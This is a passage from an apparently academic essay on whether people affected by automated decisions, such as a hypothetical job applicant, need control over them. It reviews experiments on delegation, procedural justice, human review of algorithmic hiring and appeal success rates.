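Other methods give similar figures. In *The Control Premium* (Owens, Grossman and Fackler, 2014), participants chose whether to bet on their own answer to a quiz question or on a partner's. If they had only wanted to maximise their expected earnings, given their beliefs about who would be right, they would have bet on themselves 56.4% of the time. They actually did so 64.9% of the time, and the average participant gave up between 8% and 15% of expected earnings to keep control.

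A simpler test, which Freundt, Herz and Kopp describe in *Choosing (not) to choose* (2026), produced a lower estimate. The researchers first gave each participant ten choices between two lotteries, adjusting one of the lotteries until the participant seemed indifferent between them. They then offered the final pair again and asked how much the participant would pay to choose between them, instead of letting another participant choose. If both lotteries are worth U to a person, the choice itself is worth d and the price of choosing is p, her options are

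choose herself: U + d − p

delegate: U

U cancels out, so she should make the choice herself only if d is greater than p. The highest price she will pay therefore equals the value she puts on choosing.

The 1,422 participants were willing to pay an average of 5% of a lottery's expected value, less than seven pence, to keep the choice between two lotteries. They seem to have been indifferent between the lotteries, because those who kept the choice split almost evenly, with 49.3% taking one and 50.7% the other. Freundt and colleagues could not tell whether people were paying for autonomy or to avoid not knowing what the other person would pick. How much people would pay was also unrelated to their scores on questionnaires about their desire for control and their sense of having it.

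### Handing a decision to a machine

If people dislike having others decide for them, they might care whether a human or a machine does so. Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020), in *On the Roots of the Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, repeated the delegation experiment in France and Japan with three kinds of agent. The agent was either a person, a program that earned nothing for anyone, or a program acting for a person who received the agent's share of the payoffs but decided nothing. Both programs chose the agent's preferred version of the project and set the effort at random, so they did not resemble modern AI systems. The table shows the average intrinsic value of the right to decide, in points, estimated for 274 principals.

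| Who decides if the principal does not | France | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| A person | 41 | 19 |
| A program acting for a passive person | 42 | 31 |
| A program acting for nobody | 37 | 41 |

When a program acts for nobody, the principal has no other person's interference to avoid and nobody to have power over. Ferreira and colleagues therefore attribute all the value in the bottom row to self-reliance, the desire to carry out one's own decision. The difference between the top two rows measures the desire for independence from other people, which was close to zero in France and negative in Japan (19 − 31 = −12). The difference between the bottom two rows measures the desire for power, which was 5 points in France and −10 in Japan by the rounded figures. Self-reliance was the only motive with a clear positive effect in either country. However, an earlier experiment with a different design found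 that people mainly wanted to avoid interference, so the question is still open.

The results from Japan give some support to a preference for human decision-makers. Participants there valued keeping the decision about half as much when the alternative was a person as when it was a program acting for nobody, so they gave it up more readily to a person. In France, whether the alternative was a person or a program made little difference. Freundt and colleagues found the opposite pattern when they replaced the human delegate with a coin toss. The average amount people would pay to choose for themselves fell by half, as if they minded losing the choice to chance less than to a stranger.

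In experiments, people also tend to delegate decisions more readily to an AI than to another person. In Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf's *Delegating in the Age of AI* (2025), people could hand over hiring and forecasting decisions to an AI and, separately, to a human. They delegated too little to both, even after learning that both outperformed them, but they were more willing to delegate to the AI. The researchers suggest that apparent distrust of algorithms may largely be a reluctance to give up decisions at all. Hüholt and Szech (2026) also found higher rates of delegation to AI for moral decisions.

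People also seem to care what a program is trying to do. In a lottery experiment that TWI, a Swiss economics institute, summarises in *trust in interactions with ai systems*, most people were happy from the start to delegate to an algorithm that maximised their expected winnings. Clearly fewer delegated to one that tried to predict their choices from earlier ones. If people needed self-determination, one would expect the reverse, since the second algorithm was designed to follow each person's own preferences.

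Participants in these experiments chose whether to make a decision themselves or delegate it to another person or a machine. In the hiring experiment, they acted as recruiters, not applicants. The results therefore do not show whether applicants would rather be judged by a human or a machine, but they are evidence against the idea that people feel they lose less by handing a decision to a human than to a machine. If people mainly want to carry out their own decisions, having another human decide will not satisfy them either.

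### Preferring not to choose

A large minority of participants would rather not decide, which the averages don't show. In Freundt and colleagues' main study, 53.8% of participants would pay to choose, 19.1% would pay nothing either way, and 27.1% would pay to have someone else choose. Those who wanted to delegate would give up an average of 9% of the lottery's expected value to do so. In a laboratory version with higher stakes, 22.8% of students would still pay to delegate.

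Some people may delegate to avoid the work of thinking about a choice. Dykstra, Exley and colleagues (2026) let people choose from a menu of investments or leave the choice to someone else. When the researchers required people to consider the options before choosing, more of them gave up the choice, even among experienced decision-makers. The researchers found few differences between demographic groups, although participants expected women to be more willing than men to give up the choice.

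Having many options can add to the burden, though less reliably than people often assume. In an experiment published in 2000, Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper set up a tasting table in a grocery shop with either 6 or 24 jams. About 30% of the shoppers who stopped at the small display bought a jar, compared with 3% of those who stopped at the large one. In a 2010 analysis of 50 such experiments, Benjamin Scheibehenne and colleagues found an average effect close to zero.

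Medical decisions have far more serious consequences, and many people evidently want a voice in them without wanting to make them. Wendy Levinson and colleagues reported in 2005 that 96% of 2,765 American adults surveyed wanted doctors to offer them choices and ask for their opinions, but 52% wanted to leave the final decision to the doctor.

Making some decisions can itself be harmful. Simona Botti, Kristina Orfali and Iyengar (2009) interviewed French and American parents whose babies had died after doctors withdrew life support. In the United States the parents had usually made the decision, while in France the doctors had. The American parents seemed to find it harder to cope and more often wondered whether things could have gone differently. In laboratory studies using imagined cases, people who made the choice also felt worse than people for whom a doctor made it. They resented having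 to decide, but would also have resented losing the option.

Upbringing also seems to affect who people want to decide for them. In a 1999 study, Iyengar and Lepper gave children in San Francisco word puzzles. White American children did best when they had picked the type of puzzle themselves, while Asian American children did best when they believed their mothers had picked it. Both groups did worse when a stranger had picked it. The Asian American children may still have needed autonomy, since self-determination theory holds that a person can act autonomously by endorsing a choice that someone close to her has made. The study shows that a person may lose nothing by giving up control to someone she trusts, but a recruiter she has never met is more like the stranger.

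### Decisions that belong to someone else

The evidence supports a modest need for some control over one's own life. The nursing-home residents seem to have gained from having more to do and decide, although the effect on their survival is doubtful. Animals that have learned to control one threat cope better with others. Most people will give up a little money to make their own choices, but in the largest money experiment, more than a quarter would pay to avoid a choice. None of these results suggests that people need control over every decision that affects them.

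The evidence is weaker still for decisions that other people are entitled to make. Residents looked after their own plants, and participants chose between their own lotteries. In the delegation experiments, the principals started with the right to decide, so the researchers measured what they would demand for giving it up. The payroll manager never had the right to decide whom the company hires. People often want more for giving up something they own than they would pay to acquire it, so even her interest in the decision might be smaller than the figures from those experiments suggest.

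The passive participants in Ferreira and colleagues' experiment, whose earnings depended on the choices of a principal and a program, were in a position much more like hers. To give them something to do, the researchers asked them to make the same decisions as the other agents, after telling them that their answers would not count. The researchers did not measure how much these participants would have valued a real say.

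How much control people need probably depends on the kind of decision. A competent patient can normally refuse treatment, so the decision is partly hers, and a hospital that let a program impose a treatment would take that control away. A defendant has no comparable authority over his sentence, nor does an applicant over a job. Their interest in control is more plausibly an interest in the choices they can make, such as whether to apply, what to disclose and whether to ask for a review. A right to contest a decision or opt out of automation gives them more choices, and anyone who finds these a burden can leave the right unused.

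## What do people judged by algorithms want from a human?

Even if the company makes the decision, the payroll manager may want it to listen to her first. Psychologists studied this wish in courts long before employers screened applicants with software. In the 1970s the psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker distinguished process control over a dispute, which is influence over what the decision-maker hears and considers, from decision control, which is power over the decision itself.

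### Process control and decision control

In an American civil trial, the two sides have process control because they choose the evidence and arguments, while the judge or jury has decision control. If they settle out of court, the two sides have both kinds of control. *A [Relational] Theory of Procedure* (Sevier, 2020) describes how Thibaut and Walker used this distinction to argue that the best arrangement depends on the dispute. In their view, if people only want to establish a fact, an impartial official can control both the process and the decision. If people are competing for something, they should control the process and leave the decision to a third party.

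Hiring decisions depend partly on facts, such as whether the payroll manager has the certificates she lists. But they also depend on how much her career gap should count against her, so on this theory she should have a chance to argue about that. The company could give her that chance and still make the decision itself. It could also do this without a human, by using a program that read her explanation and changed her score because of it. She would then have process control over an automated decision.

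In *Procedure*, LaTour, Houlden and colleagues, including Thibaut and Walker, argued that a democracy can identify acceptable procedures only after considering how the participants see them. *How litigants evaluate the characteristics of legal procedures* reports a survey of 413 people with civil cases in California, Oregon and Utah. They tended to judge procedures by who had control, but they preferred a third party to have it. They especially liked having a lawyer speak for them, and least liked procedures in which they spoke freely with the other side.

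### Why people value a hearing

Thibaut and Walker thought people want process control because it helps them get a better outcome. In 1988, the psychologists Allan Lind and Tom Tyler proposed that people also value a hearing because it shows that those in authority respect them as members of the group. A hearing that cannot change the outcome is worthless on Thibaut and Walker's account but may still be worth having on Lind and Tyler's.

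In a 1990 study by Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley, 179 students worked on a task after an experimenter set them a goal. Some students gave their views before the experimenter set the goal, some gave them afterwards, when it was too late to change it, and the rest had no chance to speak. Students who spoke too late still rated the procedure as fairer than those who never spoke did, and students who spoke in time rated it as fairer still.

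Both accounts therefore seem partly right. Influence may explain why speaking in time was better than speaking too late, but it cannot explain why speaking too late was better than not speaking at all. Lind and colleagues also asked the students how much control they felt they had. Feeling in control accounted for some but not all of the benefit of speaking, so a hearing appears to give people something besides a sense of agency.

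People may value a chance to speak even if they don't use it. In *Action or opportunity*, a laboratory experiment with 100 undergraduates, the opportunity to speak predicted how fair participants thought the procedure was, but speaking did not. If this holds for hiring, a right to ask for a human could benefit applicants who never ask. However, the study measured perceived fairness, and an applicant can think a procedure is fair without feeling that she had any control over it.

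### A human reviewer or a second look?

Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2023), in *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review*, suggested that people prefer a human to review an algorithm's decision because they think a human is easier to influence, which improves their chance of a good outcome. In their online study, people with a stronger desire for control over their lives had a stronger preference for human review. They also valued interaction with the reviewer because it let them influence the review and make sure the reviewer understood them.

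This is some of the best evidence for the agency argument, because it gives a reason why a human in particular might increase people's sense of agency. But it is a correlation that other differences between people could explain. In Freundt and colleagues' lottery experiment, people's desire for control did not predict how much they would pay to choose for themselves. Applicants who hope to sway a human might also worry about how easily others could do the same.

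Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, separated having a human involved from being able to contest a decision. They gave 267 people a story about Kim, who applies to a bank for a loan and receives a rejection a few hours later. The story varied at random in four ways:

- The loan was for a house or a holiday.
- The bank either explained how each piece of information had counted and what would have changed the result, or did not.
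- The program decided alone, or a bank employee checked the cases in which it had low confidence.
- Kim could not contest the rejection, could object and add information for the same system to consider, or could ask a different human to decide again using the original information.

Being able to contest the decision clearly made the procedure seem fairer. Having an employee check uncertain cases made no detectable difference to perceived fairness, and the data were about seven times more likely if the check had no effect than if it had one. Participants rated the process as slightly less consistent and more biased when an employee was involved, though the researchers had not planned that comparison.

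Participants also rated, on a scale from −3 to 3, how much Kim could express views during the process and influence its outcome. The table gives the average ratings.

| What Kim could do after the rejection | Could express views | Could influence the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −1.84 | −1.69 |
| Object and add information | −0.81 | −1.21 |
| Ask another human to decide again | −0.65 | −1.30 |

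The question about influence comes close to measuring the judgement of agency. People thought that contesting the decision gave Kim slightly more influence, but still hardly any. They also thought that a new decision by a human gave Kim no more influence than a review by the same system with new information. They did consider human review more ethical, which fits an argument from dignity better than one from agency.

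The comparison is somewhat unfair to human reviewers because Kim could not add information and have a new human consider it, which is what the payroll manager would want. In an earlier study by Lyons and colleagues, which Yurrita and colleagues discuss, people preferred appeals that allowed new information because these gave them a voice. When forced to make trade-offs, they cared more about the type of review and how long it took than about who did it. Participants in the loan study were also judging what happened to Kim, and they might have felt differently about their own rejection.

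Despite the ratings, 75 of the 267 participants wrote that they wanted more human involvement, whether or not an employee already checked uncertain cases. Another study suggests why the employee made so little difference to the ratings. Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, asked 223 people about a city that looks for illegal holiday rentals. Participants thought a human working with an AI system was more able and more benevolent than the system alone. Their views of the decision-maker's ability and integrity seemed to explain why human involvement made the process look fairer. People can form such views without feeling any control.

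### A warning from the city

In *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025), the same research group also interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes to holidaymakers. Each read a fictional letter from their city accusing them of renting out their home illegally. The letter mentioned an AI system and warned of a penalty of up to €21,750. In the scenario, they had six weeks to object by telephone. The researchers based the story on a system that Amsterdam had planned but not put into use by January 2024, so the interviews show what people expect to need if a system flags them, not what flagged people have needed.

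Everyone first wanted to know why the system had picked them out. An information sheet listed how much each factor had contributed to the risk score, with their street code at the top, but this did not help them. One landlord asked for a concrete reason instead of "these numbers". They wanted to know which rule they had broken and what the evidence was, which is close to Henin and Le Métayer's idea of a justification. How the AI worked mattered mainly to people with technical knowledge, or to those who imagined having to prove that they had never rented out their home.

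They generally preferred a human reviewer because they thought an AI system could not change its own result, whereas a person could deal with unclear cases and answer questions the city had not anticipated. They wanted the reviewer to listen, and one dreaded a "nameless bureaucrat who doesn't really deal with my issue". Many also wanted an independent third party with legal and technical knowledge to ask questions for them, much as the litigants wanted a lawyer. Some thought that challenging the system itself, rather than one result, would only be realistic if the people it had wrongly flagged acted together.

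These are requests for process control, and most of them require another person. But the interviewees also agreed that correcting the AI's mistakes should not be their job. One wanted city employees to challenge the system before sending any letters, and a few wanted compensation for the time an innocent person would lose. They would apparently have been pleased if an official caught every mistake in advance, even though that would leave them nothing to contest or control.

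### How much control is enough?

People who use an algorithm sometimes want only a little control over it. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016), participants forecast outcomes such as students' test scores and could earn more by being accurate. They chose whether to rely on their own forecasts or an algorithm's. In one experiment, 47% chose the algorithm when they could not change its forecasts. When they could adjust each forecast by up to two percentile points, too little to make much difference, 68% chose it. Allowing adjustments of up to ten points raised the figure only to 70%.

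Dietvorst and colleagues concluded that people wanted some control over the forecasts but not necessarily more of it. This seems to help defenders of the agency argument, since even a limited right might then satisfy people, but it equally helps companies that want to offer applicants as little as possible. However, the participants were operators who adjusted forecasts about other people. The payroll manager might be less satisfied with being able to change her own score by two points if she was ten points below the cut-off.

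People do not always prefer a human to judge them. *Worse Than Human?* (2022) describes a survey that asked consumers whether they wanted a human or an algorithm to make various decisions about them. According to Brookings' *When do consumers prefer algorithmic versus human decisionmakers*, they chose the algorithm 52.2% of the time and were especially receptive when it offered a practical advantage. An applicant might therefore ask for a human only because she assumes the program makes more mistakes. To test this, researchers have to tell people how often a system is wrong.

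### What 1,919 job seekers chose

In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) studied 1,919 people looking for work in the United States. Three-quarters said that an AI system had evaluated them before. Each participant saw eight pairs of hiring systems and chose which one in each pair they would rather have evaluate them.

The researchers randomly varied six features of the descriptions. The AI either decided alone, screened applicants before a human decided, or made suggestions to a human who decided. The system wrongly rejected about 10%, 20% or 30% of qualified applicants. The other four features were either present or absent: a meaningful explanation, the option of a human evaluation from the start, a human review after a rejection, and an independent audit for bias.

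Because the features varied independently, the researchers could estimate how much each one changed the chance that people chose a system, averaged over the other features. For example, people chose a system 32.0% of the time when its AI decided alone and 60.4% of the time when the AI made suggestions to a human. The table gives the estimated effects in percentage points.

| Change to the system | Effect on the chance of being chosen |
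|---|---|
| A human decides after AI suggestions, instead of AI alone | +28.7 |
| A human decides after AI screening, instead of AI alone | +25.7 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | +28.5 |
| Human review after a rejection | +15.6 |
| Human evaluation available from the start | +12.9 |
| Meaningful explanation | +12.8 |
| Independent bias audit | +6.8 |

Together, the two arrangements with a human raised the chance by 27.2 percentage points (0.272 on Wang and colleagues' scale from 0 to 1). This was statistically indistinguishable from the effect of wrongly rejecting 20 fewer of every 100 qualified applicants. Job seekers therefore care a great deal about having a human decide, even when they know how often the system makes mistakes. But the figures are averages over many combinations, so they don't mean that a majority would trade fewer wrongful rejections for a human's involvement.

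The bias audit mattered least to them, but New York City law requires one for certain hiring tools. Employers there must also tell applicants how to request an alternative process, but the rules do not require them to provide one.

The result for AI screening is more surprising. Wang and colleagues used the term to mean that a human would decide only among the applicants the AI had let through, which may well be how the payroll manager's company works. Participants valued this arrangement almost as much as one in which a human could see every application. They may not have noticed the difference, since they were told only that the AI screened applicants first and a human decided. If so, much of what they valued was having a human somewhere in the process, which is less than a right to a human decision would give them.

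### Does an appeal matter more when mistakes are common?

Wang and colleagues wanted to know whether people value an appeal only because it corrects mistakes. If they do, an appeal should be worth more to them when the system makes more mistakes. The results make it possible to work out roughly how much more. Reducing wrongful rejections by 20 points raised the chance of being chosen by 28.5 points, so each point was worth

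28.5 / 20 = 1.425

Suppose job seekers expect appeals to correct half of all wrongful rejections, and value them for nothing else. Appeals would then correct 15 in 100 when the system wrongly rejects 30%, and 5 in 100 when it wrongly rejects 10%. The value of an appeal would be

at 30%: 15 × 1.425 = 21.4

at 10%: 5 × 1.425 = 7.1

It should therefore rise by about 14 points between the lowest and the highest error rate. In the experiment it rose by 0.1 points.

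An imprecise experiment can miss a real effect, so a small, statistically insignificant change does not prove that nothing changed. The researchers therefore used an equivalence test. Before looking at the data, they decided that a change of up to 5 points in either direction would be too small to matter. They then calculated a 90% confidence interval for the change, which is the range of values reasonably compatible with the data. If the whole interval lies between −5 and +5, the test rules out a change big enough to matter. The 5-point limit is a judgement, but the researchers also tried a stricter limit of 3.

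| Feature | Change in its value as errors rise from 10% to 30% | 90% confidence interval | Inside ±5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human review after a rejection | +0.1 | −2.0 to +2.2 | Yes |
| Human evaluation from the start | +0.5 | −1.6 to +2.6 | Yes |
| Explanation | +1.0 | −1.1 to +3.0 | Yes |
| Bias audit | +1.2 | −0.9 to +3.2 | Yes |
| Human involvement in the decision | −4.6 | −6.7 to −2.5 | No |

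The appeal passed even the stricter test. Human involvement failed the original test because its interval extends to −6.7, so its value may have changed by more than the researchers were willing to ignore. But if people want a human to correct mistakes, they should value human involvement more as errors increase, and the estimates moved the other way. Having a human decide raised a system's chance of being chosen by 28.5 percentage points when the system wrongly rejected 10% of qualified applicants, 28.9 points when it rejected 20%, and 23.9 points when it rejected 30%.

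One possible reason for the drop is that the error rate described the whole system. A human who is in charge while the system wrongly rejects 30% of qualified applicants is evidently not catching many mistakes. The drop may also be partly an artefact, because it was no longer significant under a different statistical model. The researchers therefore don't claim that people value a human less when errors are common.

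### Agency, respect or habit?

The experiment makes it hard to argue that job seekers want appeals only to correct mistakes, but it does not show what else they want. Wang and colleagues point out that applicants might doubt that appeals work in a system that makes many mistakes, and this doubt would cancel out their greater need for appeals. Applicants might also take the offer of an appeal as a sign that the system is better than its stated error rate.

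A simpler possibility is that participants counted up the attractive features of each system without thinking about how they fit together. Their pay suggests the survey took about five minutes. They valued the option of a human evaluation from the start equally whether or not a human made the decision anyway, though it ought to be worth much less when a human did. If people were just adding up good features, the value of an appeal would stay the same whatever their reason for wanting one.

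Even if participants thought carefully, several motives could explain why the value they placed on an appeal did not depend on the error rate. They might see an appeal as a mark of respect, think it undignified for a machine to have the last word, or distrust unaccountable systems. They might also want a sense of agency, since an appeal gives a rejected applicant something to do. But the value they placed on the bias audit did not depend on the error rate either, and a need for agency would not explain that, because an audit gives the applicant nothing to do.

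The effect sizes fit the agency argument poorly. Appeals and the option of a human evaluation should do the most for an applicant's sense of agency, because they require her to act, but they mattered only about half as much as having a human decide. A defender of the argument could reply, following Lyons and colleagues, that applicants expect to influence a human through what they write. That is plausible if the reviewer talks to them, but less so if a stranger decides alone from a pile of applications. The experiment did not measure how much influence participants expected to have in either case.

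Finally, participants only had to pick the better of two imaginary systems. They could not reject both, and choosing a system with a human decision-maker, an appeal or an explanation took no extra time or effort. A real appeal takes time and effort, and it may fail. Adding a human reviewer can also make an automated system's decisions worse, as it did in an experiment that Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop* (2024) describes. Wang and colleagues' participants were more willing to apply to employers that use AI in hiring (3.24 on a five-point scale) than to agree that such employers have the right to decide this way (2.85), so some would evidently put up with a procedure they disliked to get a job. None of these studies followed anyone after a real rejection, so they are evidence that people prefer a human decision, but not that they need one.

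## Does a human decision-maker give the affected person control?

Many job seekers want a human to decide, but a human decision may not give them any control. If a recruiter replaces the screening program and rejects the payroll manager's application, only the recruiter has gained control over the decision. According to this objection, anyone who defends a right to a human decision on grounds of agency confuses the recruiter's agency with the applicant's.

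A defender can answer that applicants need influence over the decision rather than the power to make it. Lazcoz and de Hert (2022), in *Humans in the GDPR and AIA Governance of Automated and Algorithmic Systems*, trace this idea to the origins of Article 22. In 1990 the European Commission wrote that institutions that decide solely on the basis of a person's "data shadow" deprive that person of the capacity to influence them. Lazcoz and de Hert conclude that human intervention by the organisation is "a precondition for human control" by the person affected, and they use "control" to mean the ability to take part and have influence.

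Human involvement may be necessary for a person to influence a decision, but it isn't sufficient, because the human could ignore her.

### What can a human do that a program can't?

The payroll manager can give a recruiter reasons, but the scoring program can't respond to them because it only counts months without paid work. A language model could read her letter and revise the score, and developers are already building software to handle appeals. *Reviewing the Reviewer* (2026) describes a system for e-commerce appeals and examines 27 test cases, 19 of which ended in a reversal. The reversals took an average of 4.9 investigative steps, compared with 2.0 for the other cases. Finding a mistake apparently takes more work than confirming a decision, so a recruiter with three minutes per file may respond to her reasons less well than a thorough program would.

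If the payroll manager's letter changes the result equally often in both cases, she has as much actual control over the program as over the recruiter. This is true even if, as some people would say, a program only reacts to words and cannot appreciate a reason, though that difference may matter for dignity.

A human can also make an exception for a case that nobody foresaw. Suppose the payroll manager volunteered to run a charity's payroll during those eighteen months, and the program has no field for unpaid work. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) calls such information "overruling evidence" and recommends letting people submit it, especially when a model predicts poorly or is very uncertain about someone. An organisation typically has no model of how every possible new fact should change a result, but a recruiter can use her judgement. A language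 model could also attempt this, though neither it nor the recruiter would have statistics to check the answer against.

A program could refer unusual cases to a human, but it may not recognise them. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's own data protection authority, warns in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that even a system that detects high uncertainty may carry on unless its designers gave it a way to hand over the case. The screening program treats the payroll manager's gap like any other. A right to contest helps because she knows what is unusual about her case and can refer it herself.

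A recruiter can be held accountable for her decisions in ways that a program cannot, because her employer can discipline her and a court can question her. But a court can hold the company responsible for the program, and adding a human may make that harder. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) describes how Detroit police arrested the wrong man after a false match by a facial recognition system. The police chief and the companies behind the system blamed the investigators, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green argues that the people who built and chose the system bore more of the responsibility.

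Accountability gives the payroll manager only indirect influence. A recruiter who may have to defend a rejection might read the file more carefully, but only if applicants can find out what happened and complain to someone who will act.

### An appeal and an opt-out compared

The formula for actual control can be used to compare the forms of the right. All the figures in this example are hypothetical. Suppose the program wrongly rejects 20 of every 100 qualified applicants, and nobody it rejects reaches the shortlist without an appeal. The payroll manager is qualified, and the program has rejected her. If she can appeal to an attentive reviewer, who overturns 60% of wrongful rejections, her control over being shortlisted is

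0.60 − 0 = 0.60

If the reviewer usually trusts the program and overturns only 5%, it is

0.05 − 0 = 0.05

A company with either reviewer could truthfully tell applicants that a human with the power to change the result considers every appeal.

Opting out is different because she must choose before she knows what the program will do. Suppose recruiters are less accurate than the program and wrongly reject 30 of every 100 qualified applicants. The effect of opting out on a qualified applicant's chance of being shortlisted is then

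0.70 − 0.80 = −0.10

She has a genuine choice, but using it worsens her odds.

For a fair comparison, the appeal has to be valued at the same early stage, when she has an 80% chance of not needing it. If she plans to appeal to the attentive reviewer should the program reject her, her overall chance is

0.80 + 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.92

| What a qualified applicant plans to do | Chance of being shortlisted | Difference from accepting the program's decision |
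|---|---|---|
| Accept the program's decision | 0.80 | 0 |
| Appeal if rejected, to the attentive reviewer | 0.92 | +0.12 |
| Appeal if rejected, to the reviewer who trusts the program | 0.81 | +0.01 |
| Opt out and have a recruiter decide | 0.70 | −0.10 |

These figures are averages, and an applicant may know that her own chances differ from them. If the program rejects everyone with a gap of more than a year, opting out raises the payroll manager's chance from zero to 0.70, which is better than the 0.60 she would get from the attentive reviewer. A right to opt out is therefore most useful to people who know in advance that they would do badly under the program, which they can know only if the company publishes its rules.

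Under exclusion, she has no request to make, but what she writes in her application may have more effect on the decision. Suppose recruiters shortlist 70% of qualified applicants who explain a long employment gap and 50% of those who don't. Being able to choose whether to explain hers gives her control of 0.20, compared with zero if a program doesn't use her letter. A program that responded to letters as recruiters do would also give her 0.20.

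### How often do appeals succeed?

Real appeals differ almost as much as these invented ones. In the United States, health insurers often require doctors to get approval before they treat a patient. According to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy organisation KFF, private insurers in the Medicare programme fully or partly refused 4.1 million such requests in 2024. Only 11.5% of the refusals led to an appeal, but 80.7% of those appeals succeeded at least in part. Appeals therefore changed about 9% of all refusals:

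0.115 × 0.807 = 0.093

The people who didn't appeal would probably have succeeded less often than those who did, since people with strong cases have more reason to try. Some appeals succeed only because a doctor supplies a missing document. Still, many patients probably had a good chance of changing the decision and never used it. The payroll manager might be even less likely to appeal, since she has no doctor's office to do the paperwork.

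The reviewer's incentives may matter too. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that in 2025 the largest insurers reversed 67% of appealed refusals in Medicare Advantage (the privately run part of Medicare), 47% in managed care under Medicaid (the programme for people on low incomes) and 43% in plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace. In Medicare Advantage, an independent body automatically reviews any refusal that the insurer upholds. A government watchdog has suggested that this encourages insurers to review their refusals closely when people first appeal, which may help explain the higher rate. Individual insurers' rates ranged from 16% to over 90%, so a patient's control over the outcome may depend heavily on which company insures her.

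Social media users in the EU have a similar right under the Digital Services Act. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users appealed internally. Independent settlement bodies overturned 52% of the cases they closed in the first half of 2025, though they reviewed only about 1,800 disputes.

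None of these figures separates decisions by software from decisions by people, at either the first stage or the appeal. They are good evidence that appeals can give people control, but not that the control comes from having a human reviewer.

### Do reviewers defer to the machine?

An applicant has little influence over a reviewer who simply follows the program. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people screened résumés with simulated AI recommendations. They picked candidates for 16 jobs from equally qualified white, Black, Hispanic and Asian men (University of Washington, *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds*, 2025). Without AI, or with neutral AI, they chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. When the AI was severely biased, they chose the candidates it favoured about 90% of the time (HCAMag, *Human decisions in recruitment mirror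 AI bias*). In a survey cited in the same article, 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said they never reject applicants without human review.

Professionals don't necessarily do better. The European Data Protection Supervisor's report describes an experiment by the European Commission's research centre with 1,400 professionals in human resources and lending. These professionals were no more inclined to follow recommendations from an AI designed to reduce bias than from one that was not, and they tended to put their company's interests before fairness. A recruiter could therefore decide independently of the program and still not be open to the payroll manager's arguments.

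Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by machine, fourteen relied on human discretion, and seven required "meaningful" human input without defining it precisely. He concluded that people generally can't provide the protection these policies promise, because they follow bad advice and reject good advice. Police in London judged facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. An independent human decision was worse for those defendants than one that followed the algorithm.

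Reviewers may also lack the time or authority to disagree. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's job centres used a program that sorted unemployed people into three groups, which received different levels of support. Advisers could officially change the result, but the European Data Protection Supervisor reports that they had heavy workloads and little training, and that some managers discouraged or forbade changes. An unemployed person could therefore have stayed in the same group even if she persuaded her adviser that it was wrong.

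There is also evidence that oversight can work. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, found smaller racial and socioeconomic disparities in investigations when staff used an algorithm than when they worked without one. The researchers estimated that the algorithm alone would also have produced larger disparities than staff and algorithm together. Professional judgement evidently helped here, but families could benefit from it without having any influence on the decision themselves.

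### When a human and a program decide together

Most of these reviewers shared the work with a program, which makes it hard to say who decided. For *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 US recruiting professionals who used generative AI. The recruiters overwhelmingly felt in control of hiring decisions. Yet AI wrote job descriptions, interview questions and scoring guides for them, and summarised interviews for managers who seldom checked the transcripts. One recruiter used an AI agent that approved 15% of applicants, whom she then moved to the next stage "almost blindly". She still felt in control because the agent only did what she told it to.

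The laboratory studies of operators suggest that these recruiters would feel less control. They may have felt in charge because they had given the instructions or because they remained responsible. Either way, a recruiter's confidence that she made the decision is poor evidence that an applicant could have influenced it.

Suppose the recruiter reads an AI summary of the payroll manager's application. Hypothetically, the summary mentions her reason for the gap in one case out of four, and a recruiter who sees the reason shortlists her with a probability of 0.60 instead of 0.20. By including the reason in her letter, she gains control of

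0.25 × (0.60 − 0.20) = 0.10

The applicant's influence would be 0.40 if the recruiter read the letter itself instead of a summary. The recruiter is equally open-minded in both cases, but the summary removes three-quarters of that influence.

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) warn in *Humans in the Loop* that a decision made by a human and a machine together can have the faults of both. For example, human bias can make a consistent program inconsistent. People often expect such decisions to combine human judgement with a machine's consistency, an expectation the paper calls the "MABA-MABA trap", after lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at".

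The law has tried to deal with humans who merely approve a machine's output, which *Liable, but Not in Control?* (Wagner, 2019) calls "quasi-automation". Guidance on Article 22 says a reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. Some cases are still hard to classify, such as when a program ranks applicants and a recruiter then looks less closely at the bottom tenth.

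A human's involvement can even make a decision harder to challenge. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) points out that the affected person then also needs to know how the human used the machine's recommendation. If the payroll manager proves that her score was wrong, the company can reply that the recruiter allowed for the error. Lazcoz and de Hert add that an organisation can avoid some of the GDPR's information rights and safeguards by meaningfully involving a human. The affected person has no right to find out about that human. The payroll manager might therefore have more rights against a program than against a recruiter who uses one.

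### Which form gives the most control?

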